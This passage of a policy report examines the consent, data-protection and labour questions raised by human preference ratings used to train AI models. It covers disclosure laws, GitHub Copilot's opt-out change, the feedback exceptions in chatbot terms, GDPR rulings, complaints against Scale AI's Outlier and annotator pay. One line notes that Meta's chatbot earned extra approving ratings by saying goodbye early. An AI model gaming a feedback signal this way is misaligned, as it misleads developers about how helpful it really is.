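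The template covers human ratings but, as OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra showed, has no separate heading for them. Ratings from a vendor could be listed under private datasets or other sources. The template has only broad bands for the amount of text, the lowest of which is anything under a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). All of HelpSteer3-Preference is roughly 60 million tokens, so the total would not reveal even a large purchase of ratings.

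California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used in development. They must state the types of labels in any labelled dataset, whether they bought or licensed the data, when they collected it, roughly how many data points it has and whether it includes personal information. On a plain reading, a set of preference labels is a labelled dataset. The phrase "used in the development" seems wide enough to cover these labels even in RLHF, though a developer might object that there they train the reward model and not the chatbot. The law also counts testing, validating and fine-tuning as training, so it should cover ratings that a developer collected only to measure a model.

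Neither law requires developers to say who the raters were, what instructions they followed, what terms they accepted or whether a language model helped them. A developer could comply with both laws even if it knew no more about its raters than what is in Scale AI's sample file.

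## The case that payment and accepted terms are enough

Most developers and data vendors would see little wrong with keeping such thin records. In their view, an annotator sells a piece of work, and the buyer owes the agreed pay and honest terms. A user who clicks a thumbs up does so voluntarily, has accepted terms that describe what the company may do with the rating, and gets the product in return. Neither has a say in how the rating is used afterwards, just as a carpenter has no say over who sits in a chair they have sold.

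If this view is right, developers don't owe it to raters to keep the uses of a rating apart. A developer could train on a rating, publish it and later use it to assess the rater, provided the terms allowed all three.

### What an annotator sells

The argument starts from the buyer's instructions, which set out which qualities count and in what order. The annotator applies that order to cases. InstructGPT's developers changed the order between training and the final measurement, so the same person could have ranked the same two answers differently at each stage without changing their opinion. In this view, sometimes called the extension model of annotation, annotators do what the designers would do themselves if they had the time. A rating then expresses the annotator's private opinion about as much as a mark given under a marking scheme expresses the examiner's.

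That describes a lot of annotation, but not all of it. InstructGPT's annotators still disagreed fairly often under shared instructions, and no guideline settles whether a tidy goldfish poem is better than a funny one. The buyer is then paying for the annotator's own taste. The contract argument still holds, because people often sell their taste. A newspaper that commissions a critic's opinion of a play can buy the right to reprint it without asking again.

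The transfer of rights can be very broad. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, the result of a task is a "work made for hire", and all ownership rights pass to the requester, the customer who posted the task, as soon as the worker performs it. The contract therefore doesn't require a requester who finds a new use for old ratings to go back to the worker. But the rights pass before the worker is paid, and the same agreement lets a requester reject work for good cause and cancel the pay. On a plain reading, a requester can own a rating that it refused to pay for, which weakens a defence that starts from the rater's pay. A supporter could answer that this is a flaw in one agreement, and that a better one would make the transfer depend on payment.

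### One rating among hundreds of thousands

A single rating also has very little effect on the finished model. Suppose 1,000 people compare the two goldfish poems and 700 prefer A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is log(700/300), or 0.847. Without one of those 700 ratings, it is log(699/300), or 0.846. With the penalty weight β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 5.44 with that rating and 5.43 without it. Real datasets have only a few ratings per pair, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so one label will usually make little difference there too. A stranger could also learn almost nothing about a rater from a bare choice of A over B.

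All of this applies more to single labels than to single people. A few contractors can supply much of a dataset, as they did for WebGPT, and a programmer who uses an AI assistant every day may accept or reject thousands of suggestions in a year. Because one label has so little effect, a developer who honours one refusal by leaving that label out loses almost nothing. But developers have reason to fear that many people will refuse, or that the people who refuse will differ from those who agree.

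Suppose users are evenly split between the two poems, and the developer asks each of them for permission to train on their choice. If 40% of those who prefer A agree but only 20% of those who prefer B do, the training data will contain two votes for A for every vote for B. The gap between the scores will be 0.69 instead of zero. At β = 0.5, a model that began by writing both poems equally often would end up writing A 80% of the time.

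Asking raters about a new use also costs money, particularly when it comes up years later. A dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference has thousands of annotators around the world, and a buyer whose file doesn't identify them could reach them only through the vendor.

The objection about skew is weaker because the samples that developers use now aren't representative either. Meta trained on hearts, which users rarely gave. An opt-out also skews the data, because people who look for a privacy setting presumably differ from people who don't. Much of the expense comes from asking late. A vendor that asked about each planned use at sign-up, with one box for training and another for work evaluation, would spend very little on it.

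### GitHub's change of policy

GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, offers an AI coding assistant called Copilot. On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out.

The announcement covers open ratings, such as thumbs up and down on suggestions, and the suggestions that a programmer accepts or modifies, which are ratings of the kind Cursor collects. GitHub may also use the programmer's requests, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and how the programmer moves through a project. It doesn't train on private code "at rest" (in storage), but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while the programmer is working.

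Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers are exempt, as are enterprise-owned repositories (project folders). Students and teachers are also exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

Everyone else has to open the Copilot settings, find "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" and choose "Disabled". That choice also applies to Microsoft and GitHub's other affiliates, and it doesn't remove any Copilot features. It takes effect only from that day on and doesn't undo training that has already happened. In GitHub's *Terms of Service*, the company promises not to collect or use the data after the opt-out, which could mean that it also stops using what it already holds. In GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, it promises only to stop collecting the data.

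GitHub's main reason is that training on interaction data improves its models. Over the previous year it had trained on interactions from Microsoft's employees, and it reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages. It expects outside programmers to supply more varied examples, and hopes the models will then suggest more secure code and catch more bugs before release. It also says that the approach "aligns with established industry practices" and that it will use its own employees' interactions too.

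The claim of better models is plausible, and Cursor's results support it. But GitHub gives no figures, and acceptance is a lenient measure of a model trained on acceptances. Meta's chatbot, for example, got some of its extra hearts by saying goodbye early. Industry practice shows users that the terms are normal, but not whether they are fair.

The idea that users get something in return for their data doesn't fit GitHub's policy well. Pro and Pro+ users already pay a subscription, and users who opt out get the same features and improved models as those who don't. GitHub is asking users to give their data for nothing, and it treats them as agreeing unless they opt out. This is less coercive than requiring data in exchange for service, since nobody loses anything by refusing. But it also means GitHub can't defend its use of the data by saying it gave users something in exchange.

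The exemption for businesses also weakens the argument about skew. Business customers presumably write a large share of the world's professional code, and GitHub is willing to train without any of it.

For users in the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub names AI development as a "legitimate interest" instead of relying on accepted terms. In data-protection law, legitimate interest is a ground for using personal data that is separate from consent and contract.

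### Ratings given after an opt-out

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can switch training off, but all three companies still reserve the right to train on the data sent when a user later clicks thumbs down on an answer.

OpenAI states in *Data controls in ChatGPT* that personal accounts share data for training by default and that users can turn this off. But if a user who has turned it off gives feedback, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* repeats this rule. Neither page gives a time limit for keeping the rated conversation.

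For personal accounts, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule. When a user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. The help page states no condition about the user's training setting. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*, an outside record of Anthropic's consumer terms, confirms that Anthropic may still train on a rated conversation after the user opts out.

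Google collects more than the conversation around the rated answer. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a user who has turned off "Keep activity" sends feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. Google may use all of this to develop its machine-learning technologies. Trained reviewers read feedback, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

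GitHub seems to be the exception. It lists thumbs ratings among the interaction data in its programme, and says the programme doesn't use interaction data from people who opt out. The contract is less clear, because its opt-out applies to "Inputs" and "Outputs", and a thumbs down is not obviously either.

| Service, personal accounts | What a rating can add to training after an opt-out | How long the company keeps it |
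|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | The entire conversation | No period on its help pages |
| Claude (Anthropic) | The entire conversation | Up to five years |
| Gemini (Google) | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and connected-app content | Up to three years, once reviewed |
| Copilot (GitHub) | Nothing, according to the announcement | No period in the announcement |

The companies have a reasonable defence. Nobody has to click, and a thumbs down is of no use to a developer who can't see the answer it refers to. Someone who complains about an answer presumably wants the company to look at it. Companies can also give notice when the user clicks. OpenAI's feedback form carries a line about training, according to its instructions for business accounts. This is much better evidence of agreement than a clause the user scrolled past a year earlier, though this report considers later whether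 people take it in.

But the defence justifies taking less data than the companies take. To learn from a thumbs down, a developer needs the rated answer and the messages that led to it, but not unrelated chats from the day before. Wanting a company to fix a fault is also different from wanting it to train on the conversation, and this user has already refused training. When that general refusal conflicts with the later click, these terms favour the company. GitHub's announcement suggests that a company can offer thumbs ratings and still honour the earlier refusal.

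The exception also undercuts the claim that a rating reveals little. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down reveals little by itself, but the user could be submitting a medical question or an employer's draft contract along with it.

### Terms that change after people join

Accepted terms carry moral weight because the person could have refused them. A programmer who joined Copilot under one promise and finds a different one in force two years later had no chance to refuse the new one when joining.

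GitHub's promises about training on users' data changed considerably. In July 2023, GitHub (2023) described a system in which individual users could opt in and explicitly consent to the use of their code as training data. It later ruled out such training. A copy of its Korean documentation from 16 April 2026, three weeks after the announcement and eight days before the change, still says that by default neither GitHub nor anyone else will train AI models on users' data, and that such training "cannot be enabled". The page had probably just not been updated yet.

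GitHub kept users out of training after April if they had already refused to share code snippets for "product improvements" under the old settings. But a user could have left sharing on because GitHub had ruled out model training, and would then have become a source of training data by default in April.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, addressed this kind of change in February 2024. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) describes a conflict of interest in which AI developers want more data and can get it most easily from their own users, but their privacy promises restrict how they can use that data. A company may be tempted to rewrite those promises quietly. The FTC warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive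 amendment" to the terms. It cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products and had changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data with third parties, and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had done much the same.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) advised clients that a retroactive change of any importance needs affirmative consent, and that an opt-out would not be enough. It also noted that the FTC was increasingly ordering companies to delete data.

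GitHub's change was hardly surreptitious, since the company announced it on its blog 30 days ahead, explained how to refuse and listed the signals it would use. It is harder to tell whether the change was retroactive. GitHub gives a date from which it will use interaction data, but doesn't clearly exclude interactions collected before then. If it trains only on data collected after that date, it isn't breaking the promise under which it collected the earlier data, and the FTC's main objection doesn't apply.

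The warning is also weaker than a rule would be, because it is a blog post by agency staff. The FTC has since removed at least three posts on AI from the same period, as Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports. This one was still on its site at the end of May 2026.

A defender of GitHub can add that no company can promise to keep its terms the same forever, and that a user who dislikes the new ones can refuse them. The FTC worried that people who choose a product for its privacy promises may find it hard to leave once the company withdraws them, but Copilot's users can change one setting and stay. This is a good reply for anyone who read the announcement. However, under GitHub's terms, continued use after 30 days' notice counts as agreement, and the notice may be only a post on the website, so programmers who missed it and kept using Copilot agreed to the change without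 knowing about it.

Anthropic handled a similar change differently. It hadn't trained on consumers' chats before August 2025 (Loizos, *Anthropic users face a new choice*, 2025). When it decided to start, it required existing users to accept or refuse by 28 September to keep using Claude (MacRumors, *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats*, 2025). The new terms applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. Every active user therefore had to choose, though some may have chosen hastily, and resuming an old chat brought in messages from before the change. Anthropic asked all its active users despite having a very large number of them, so cost is a poor excuse for not asking.

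### Better terms for customers who can bargain

GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise not to train on business customers' data by default. GitHub's data protection agreement prohibits such training unless the customer authorizes it. If training on people's interactions is as harmless and beneficial as developers suggest, critics can fairly ask why business customers, who have lawyers, don't accept it.

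Developers have several answers. A company's code may contain its clients' secrets, which it has no right to license. Business customers also tend to pay more, partly for stronger protection. Bargaining power doesn't explain every exemption, since GitHub also exempted students and teachers, who have very little. Individuals can get much the same protection for free by changing a setting.

The point about secrets is correct, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two groups, because people also use personal accounts for work. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on institutional code unless they have turned off training and obtained prior written approval. The university evidently doesn't consider the default terms adequate for its own code.

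Even the protection for business accounts has an exception for ratings. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* applies the same exception to commercial accounts as to personal ones, so an employee who clicks a thumbs down can release a whole conversation for training. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can prevent this by switching off the rating buttons for everyone. The customer who signed the contract can therefore refuse on the organisation's behalf, while the employee who does the rating can only choose whether to click.

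The free setting is the developers' best answer, and it narrows the difference. But individuals still have to opt out of training, while businesses are excluded unless they agree. GitHub can also revise the individual terms again on 30 days' notice, whereas it needs a business customer's authorization before it can train on that customer's data.

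## The case that a rating stays its author's personal data

Supporters of the data-protection view think a rating is its author's personal data because it records what a particular person thought. European data-protection law doesn't treat such information as something people can sell outright, so on this view the rater keeps some rights over the rating after the vendor has paid. Similarly, a hospital may own the file that holds a patient's records, but the patient can still ask to see them, have mistakes corrected and object to some uses, and signing a form on arrival doesn't give those rights away.

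The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines "personal data" as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and a controller needs one of six legal grounds for using it. The three that matter here are the person's consent, the need to carry out a contract with that person, and the controller's legitimate interest, as long as the person's own interests don't outweigh it. The controller must also tell people what it collects and why, and give them a copy of their data if they ask. It may reuse the data only for purposes compatible with the original one, unless the person consents or a specific law allows more. A vendor that has paid its annotators in full still has all these duties.

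This helps raters only if ratings are personal data. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, has twice ruled on written judgements that look a lot like ratings.

### Nowak and the examiner's comments

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam and in 2010 asked the institute that ran it for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent some documents but withheld his exam script, arguing that it wasn't personal data. The Irish data-protection commissioner agreed. The case reached the Court of Justice, which decided in December 2017 that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were Nowak's personal data.

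The Court read "any information" broadly enough to include opinions. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and the examiner's comments met all three tests. They gave an opinion of Nowak's performance, the institute collected them to evaluate him, and they could keep him out of a profession.

The Court said the same comments were also information about the examiner, so one judgement can be the personal data of two people. When a reader rejects goldfish poem A, the choice is information about both the reader and the poet if a human wrote the poem, but only the reader has any rights in the choice if a chatbot wrote it.

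The right to correct personal data covers mistakes in the record, such as an exam script filed under another candidate's name. It didn't entitle Nowak to rewrite his answers, because a wrong answer is an accurate record of what the candidate knew that day. By the same reasoning, a rater could have a misrecorded click corrected, but couldn't insist on changing a rating because they had since changed their mind.

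### EDPS v SRB and the coded comments

*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) describes the second case, which began with a failed Spanish bank. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, took charge of closing down or rescuing Banco Popular Español. It later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and passed 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, the consultancy that had valued the bank. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could match to a name.

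Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, found that it should have. The SRB won in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and the EDPS appealed.

The General Court had wanted the EDPS to examine the content, purpose or effects of the comments before concluding that they related to their authors. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU agreed with the EDPS that this was unnecessary, since everyone accepted that the comments expressed personal views. Such views are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who expresses them, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

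The EDPS argued that coded data is always personal as long as somebody holds the key. The Court rejected this and decided that whether the data is personal depends on who has it, so a comment can be personal data for the SRB and not for Deloitte. Chiara draws four conditions from the judgment for coded data not to be personal for its recipient. The controller must have taken measures that stop the recipient from attributing the data to anyone, and the recipient must be unable to undo them. The recipient must also have no other realistic way of identifying the person, and must not pass the data to someone who has one.

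The Court also decided that the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, and that whether people are identifiable is judged from the controller's point of view. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte beforehand, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court reads that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

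### A preference label at the vendor and at the developer

Suppose an annotator in Lyon signs up with a data vendor, picks goldfish poem A and writes "neater rhymes" in the box for reasons. The rating is almost certainly her personal data while the vendor holds it, because it expresses her taste and the vendor has her name and bank details. The vendor must tell her at sign-up who will receive her ratings, or at least what kinds of company. It must give her a copy if she asks, and since a 2023 ruling about the Austrian postal service, she can usually also demand the recipients' names. The vendor needs a legal ground for selling the rating, and her contract provides a good one, because she agreed to produce ratings for the vendor to deliver to customers.

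The vendor then sends the developer a file like Scale AI's sample, which doesn't identify the rater. The developer sees a request, two poems, a choice and two words of explanation. If it has no realistic way of identifying the woman in Lyon from these, the rating is probably not personal data for the developer, in which case the GDPR gives her no rights against the developer. The developer would not have to send her a copy, consider her objection or check whether a new use is compatible with the old one. She can still hold the vendor to its duties, and the vendor can stop delivering her future ratings. Whether the vendor can get the earlier ones back depends on its contract with the developer.

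Much therefore depends on what the holder can find out.

| Who holds the rating | Can the holder find the rater? | Personal data for this holder? |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor that recruited the annotator | Yes, from account and payment records | Yes |
| A developer with a file like Scale AI's sample | Usually not | Probably not |
| A developer that screens annotators itself, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT | Yes, if it kept the records | Yes |
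| A company that logs its own users' thumbs or accepted code | Yes, through the account | Yes |
| Someone who downloads a public dataset with written reasons | Rarely | Probably not, unless a reason gives its author away |

Users have a stronger case than annotators that their ratings remain their personal data. The company that trains on a programmer's accepted suggestions usually also runs the programmer's account, so the data doesn't pass to another company, where the programmer's rights over it might end. Removing account names before training doesn't weaken this case if the company can put them back, or if the conversation itself shows who wrote it.

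If ratings are still personal data when they reach the developer, the developer can't rely on the vendor's paperwork alone. The law firm Sidley, in *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), advises companies that buy datasets to check how the seller obtained them, because an AI developer is responsible for its own use of the data. Sidley was writing about scraped web pages, but the principle applies to bought ratings too.

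Under the ruling, a developer that asks for better records may also take on duties that it would avoid by buying the least detailed file. Each of Deloitte's codes belonged to a single comment, but a code that stays with one rater across 4,000 ratings, with written reasons, could reveal a good deal about that person. The GDPR counts "singling out" among the ways of identifying someone.

Supporters of the data-protection view can reply that the vendor must still tell annotators about the developer at the start. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, makes the same argument for the users whose chats the contractors rate. The contractors on the project, which OpenAI calls Lily, don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates roughly where the user lives. Constantin argues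 that OpenAI's duty to inform users arose when it collected their conversations, so it makes no difference whether a contractor could identify anyone. This seems right, but a notice only tells people where their data will go first and gives them no control over what the recipient does next.

### Reusing the score on a support call

Purpose limitation is the GDPR principle most relevant to reuse. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility. The controller need not apply them if the person has consented to the new use or a specific law allows it.

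Suppose a phone company records support calls. A supervisor listens to one in which an agent explains a bill, and gives it 2 out of 5 with the comment "correct but curt". The company has told staff that it uses these scores for coaching and bonuses. A year later, it wants to train a support chatbot on the transcripts and scores, using a reward model that learns which replies supervisors like. Under *Nowak*, the score is personal data of both the agent and the supervisor. The transcript probably contains the customer's personal data as well.

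The first factor is the link between the two purposes. They are somewhat linked, because both are meant to improve support and rely on the same judgement of quality. But the company collected the score to help or reward a particular agent, and now wants to use it to build a product. The link would be closer if the original notice had mentioned improving the company's support tools.

The context, including the relationship between the agents and the controller, counts against the company. An agent expects a supervisor to discuss a poor score at the next review. But few agents who started before the company had a chatbot would have expected to help train one, and none could have refused to let the company score their calls.

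A score of 2 is not sensitive, but in the call it rates, a customer may have explained that a bill went unpaid because of a hospital stay, and the supervisor's comment may mention the agent's own illness. The GDPR protects health data more strictly than other personal data, so the company would need to remove such passages or find a separate justification for using them.

The consequences for the people concerned are harder to judge. Being one of thousands of training examples affects the agent less than the original use of the scores, which could cost them a bonus. But if the chatbot works, the company may need fewer agents, and losing a job seems to be among the possible consequences that Article 6(4) covers. The company could answer that it would have built the chatbot anyway and that no single agent's scores made the difference.

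The last factor is safeguards, where the company can do most to help its case. It could replace names with codes, delete the voice recordings and leave out the comments.

The law doesn't assign weights to the five factors, so two careful lawyers could reach different answers. A company that did all this and told its staff beforehand would have a reasonable case that the new use is compatible, but one that left names in the file and told nobody probably wouldn't.

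Reuse in the other direction is much harder to justify. Suppose a vendor collects comparisons only to train a chatbot, and later uses them to decide which annotators to drop. This affects annotators directly and seriously, and replacing their names with codes can't help because the vendor has to know who gave each rating. A vendor that wants to do this should tell annotators when they join, so that evaluating their work is one of the original purposes.

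According to the GDPR's preamble, a new use that is compatible with the original purpose doesn't need a new legal ground, although the controller must tell people about it first. The claim that every new use of a rating needs its own ground therefore slightly overstates the law. Purpose limitation also has little effect on ordinary annotation, because annotators are told that their ratings will be used to train a chatbot. It mainly restricts what happens to those ratings afterwards.

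Purpose limitation restricts the reuse of ratings only if the original purpose was specific. A 2024 complaint against Twitter, published by privacy-web.nl, argued that the company had named a technology, "machine learning or artificial intelligence models", instead of a purpose. The same objection could apply to a vendor's terms that say it collects ratings "to develop AI". That phrase could cover a poetry chatbot, a weapons system or software that ranks the raters themselves, so almost any reuse would be compatible with it.

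### Consent from people who need the work

Consent is usually suspect when an employer asks for it, so it may not settle a doubtful case. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which means people must be able to refuse or withdraw it later without suffering for it. The support agent may worry that refusing will look uncooperative at her next review, even if her manager would never hold it against her.

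The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, therefore considers it problematic for employers to rely on consent in most cases. Its 2020 guidelines accept consent in an example where a film crew records part of an office and employees who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. The phone company could try something similar by having an outside organization collect its agents' answers, so that managers wouldn't learn who had refused.

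Most annotators are freelancers, but a vendor that decides who gets the next task has much the same power over them as an employer. It probably has less power over those who work through several platforms.

The alternative is legitimate interest. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI making the impossible possible*, describes it as the main legal ground for training AI on scraped web pages, subject to a three-part test. The controller must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own. The phone company would pass the first part easily, since wanting a better chatbot is lawful. The second part is harder to pass, because the company doesn't need the rest of the data if scores without names, or calls from volunteers, would train the chatbot nearly as well. The third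 part largely overlaps with the compatibility factors.

Under legitimate interest, the company doesn't have to ask permission, but an agent can object on grounds relating to her own situation. The company must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This gives her less than a free choice, but possibly more than a consent form she is afraid not to sign. Legitimate interest isn't enough on its own for health data, or for biometric data that identifies someone. The company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. A German case about the HR software Workday established that an employer can't avoid these rules through an agreement with a works council.

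Reed Smith's advice is based on the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which concern data that developers often take without people knowing. Sidley explains that consent is unworkable there partly because the developer usually has no direct relationship with those people. Vendors and employers do know their raters and could ask for consent, though they can't be sure that the consent would be valid.

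*The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), examined an August 2026 notice on screen monitoring at Outlier, Scale AI's platform. On some projects, software captures an annotator's screen about once a minute. Scale AI says it relies on legitimate interest for this, not consent. Annotators who refuse can't start or continue paid sessions on those projects, but they can still work on unmonitored ones. An automated detection can also lead to a suspended account or withheld pay. By relying on legitimate interest, Scale AI is at least candid about how little choice annotators have, but it then has to show that its interest outweighs theirs.

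### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of annotators on Outlier, each on behalf of an individual worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. The complaints didn't go to a single lead regulator because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU (Rijo 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The four authorities could in principle reach different conclusions.

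The first grievance is tracking. noyb alleges that while annotators worked, Outlier sent details such as their IP addresses and the pages they were on to outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. According to Popular AI, which cites Reuters, researchers found as many as 19 trackers, along with activity records that could be used to replay a work session. The second is that Outlier repeatedly made annotators verify their identity through a company called Persona, using images of official documents and video of their faces. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* calls these checks invasive and says annotators had to complete them to earn money on the platform. The third is that, according to noyb, four annotators asked Scale AI for their own data and got no answer.

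Scale AI told The Register that the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. It also told Reuters that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and make sure people are paid correctly. It said that it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train its customers' models.

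No regulator had ruled when Rijo reported the complaints on 28 October, and Popular AI found the same on 3 November.

The trade in Outlier accounts gives Scale AI a real reason to check who its annotators are, but it doesn't explain sending details of their work to social networks. If noyb is right about the trackers, Scale AI will need another justification for them. Its appeal to consent is also open to the objection that people who need the work may not feel free to refuse. A legitimate interest alone wouldn't be enough to justify facial checks.

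The complaints mostly concern data that Outlier collects around the ratings, and noyb doesn't object to training on the ratings themselves. The unanswered requests bear most directly on what raters are owed. If a rating is personal data in the vendor's hands, an annotator who requests her data should get a copy of the rating and be told which companies received it. Without an answer, she can't find out where her ratings went or object to their use.

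### The Digital Omnibus

The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, which would have rewritten the GDPR's definition of personal data. White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the new wording would have established that data isn't necessarily personal even if it could be used to identify someone. Chiara sees the new definition as an attempt to write recent rulings, particularly *EDPS v SRB*, into law. The EDPS and the EDPB objected that it would narrow the definition considerably.

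The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition and added standards for coded data. They also accepted some changes that make AI training easier, including a provision on the use of sensitive data with safeguards. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the result as more AI training and less data protection.

Keeping the old definition helps raters less than it might seem to, because the Court of Justice was interpreting that definition when it decided that coded data may not be personal for everyone who holds it. A developer with a file of ratings that looks anonymous could still argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The new standards for coded data could matter more, depending on how strict they turn out to be.

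*Digitaler Omnibus* reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data-protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work, and annotators on Outlier tried to make the same kind of request.

None of this is law yet. The institutions can't begin negotiating until the European Parliament has a position, and its members have tabled over 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December 2026 that Parliament's talks had paused after a split within its largest political group, the European People's Party. The federation wants the package to go further but has no obvious reason to invent a delay.

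### Labels without opinions and raters outside Europe

One objection is that many ratings don't express the rater's own opinion. An annotator who has to prefer the answer with the correct sum, or who follows twenty pages of instructions on tone, may choose an answer she dislikes. In *EDPS v SRB*, everyone agreed that the comments were their authors' own views, and the Court relied on that agreement. A developer could dispute that a preference label is the rater's own view, and for some labels it would have a reasonable argument.

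The contract view's comparison with an examiner doesn't help the developer much, because in *Nowak* the Court treated an examiner's comments as information about the examiner too. It didn't ask how much of the assessment came from the institute's instructions.

A label can also relate to its rater without expressing an opinion. Under *Nowak*, information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect, and vendors check annotators' labels against those of experts to decide who keeps getting work. An annotator who picks the wrong sum reveals nothing about her taste, but she can lose her job over it. Even a mechanical label is therefore probably personal data when the vendor holds it. The case is weaker for a developer that uses the label only for training, since neither the purpose nor the effect then concerns the rater, though such a developer often cannot identify the rater anyway.

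A more serious objection is that the GDPR doesn't protect most of the world's annotators. Many of the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, were in the United States, India or Egypt. An annotator in India who works for an American vendor and an American developer normally has no rights under the GDPR, even if the chatbot is sold in the EU.

The vendor's location can matter as much as the rater's. The GDPR covers American companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, which is one reason noyb can complain about Scale AI. It also covers data that a company handles as part of an EU office's activities, wherever the people concerned live. Translated, which supplied the non-English ratings for HelpSteer3-Preference, is based in Rome, so an annotator who worked for it in Jakarta may well have had the same rights as one in Milan. Some other countries have similar laws. Kenya,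 where many annotators live, has had a data-protection act with a purpose-limitation rule since 2019.

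## The case that raters are owed labour rights and a say

Suppose the annotator in Lyon has every protection that proponents of the data-protection view want for her. The vendor tells her where her ratings go, sends her a copy and listens when she objects. She may still earn less than the minimum wage once she counts her unpaid hours, and the vendor may have no work for her next week. A chatbot trained partly on her ratings also talks to millions of people who had no say in what it learned.

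Labour advocates think the real wrong is low pay, insecure work and a lack of bargaining power, none of which a better consent form would change. A related argument from political philosophy is that because raters help to decide how a widely used model behaves, they, or the public they stand in for, should have some standing in that decision.

### Pay and unpaid time

The Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and conducted 15 long interviews for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

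Much of their time was unpaid. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30% said they got paid for waiting. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

The conditions also affect the ratings. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work.

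A survey of 160 people is too small to represent the whole workforce, and a union has an interest in the result. But journalists found similar problems. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, they contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 at length, mostly about Outlier and its competitors. One man in Brighton spent 36 paid hours and 12 unpaid training hours on Outlier over three months. The unpaid hours cut his effective pay from $15 an hour to $11.25, below the UK minimum wage.

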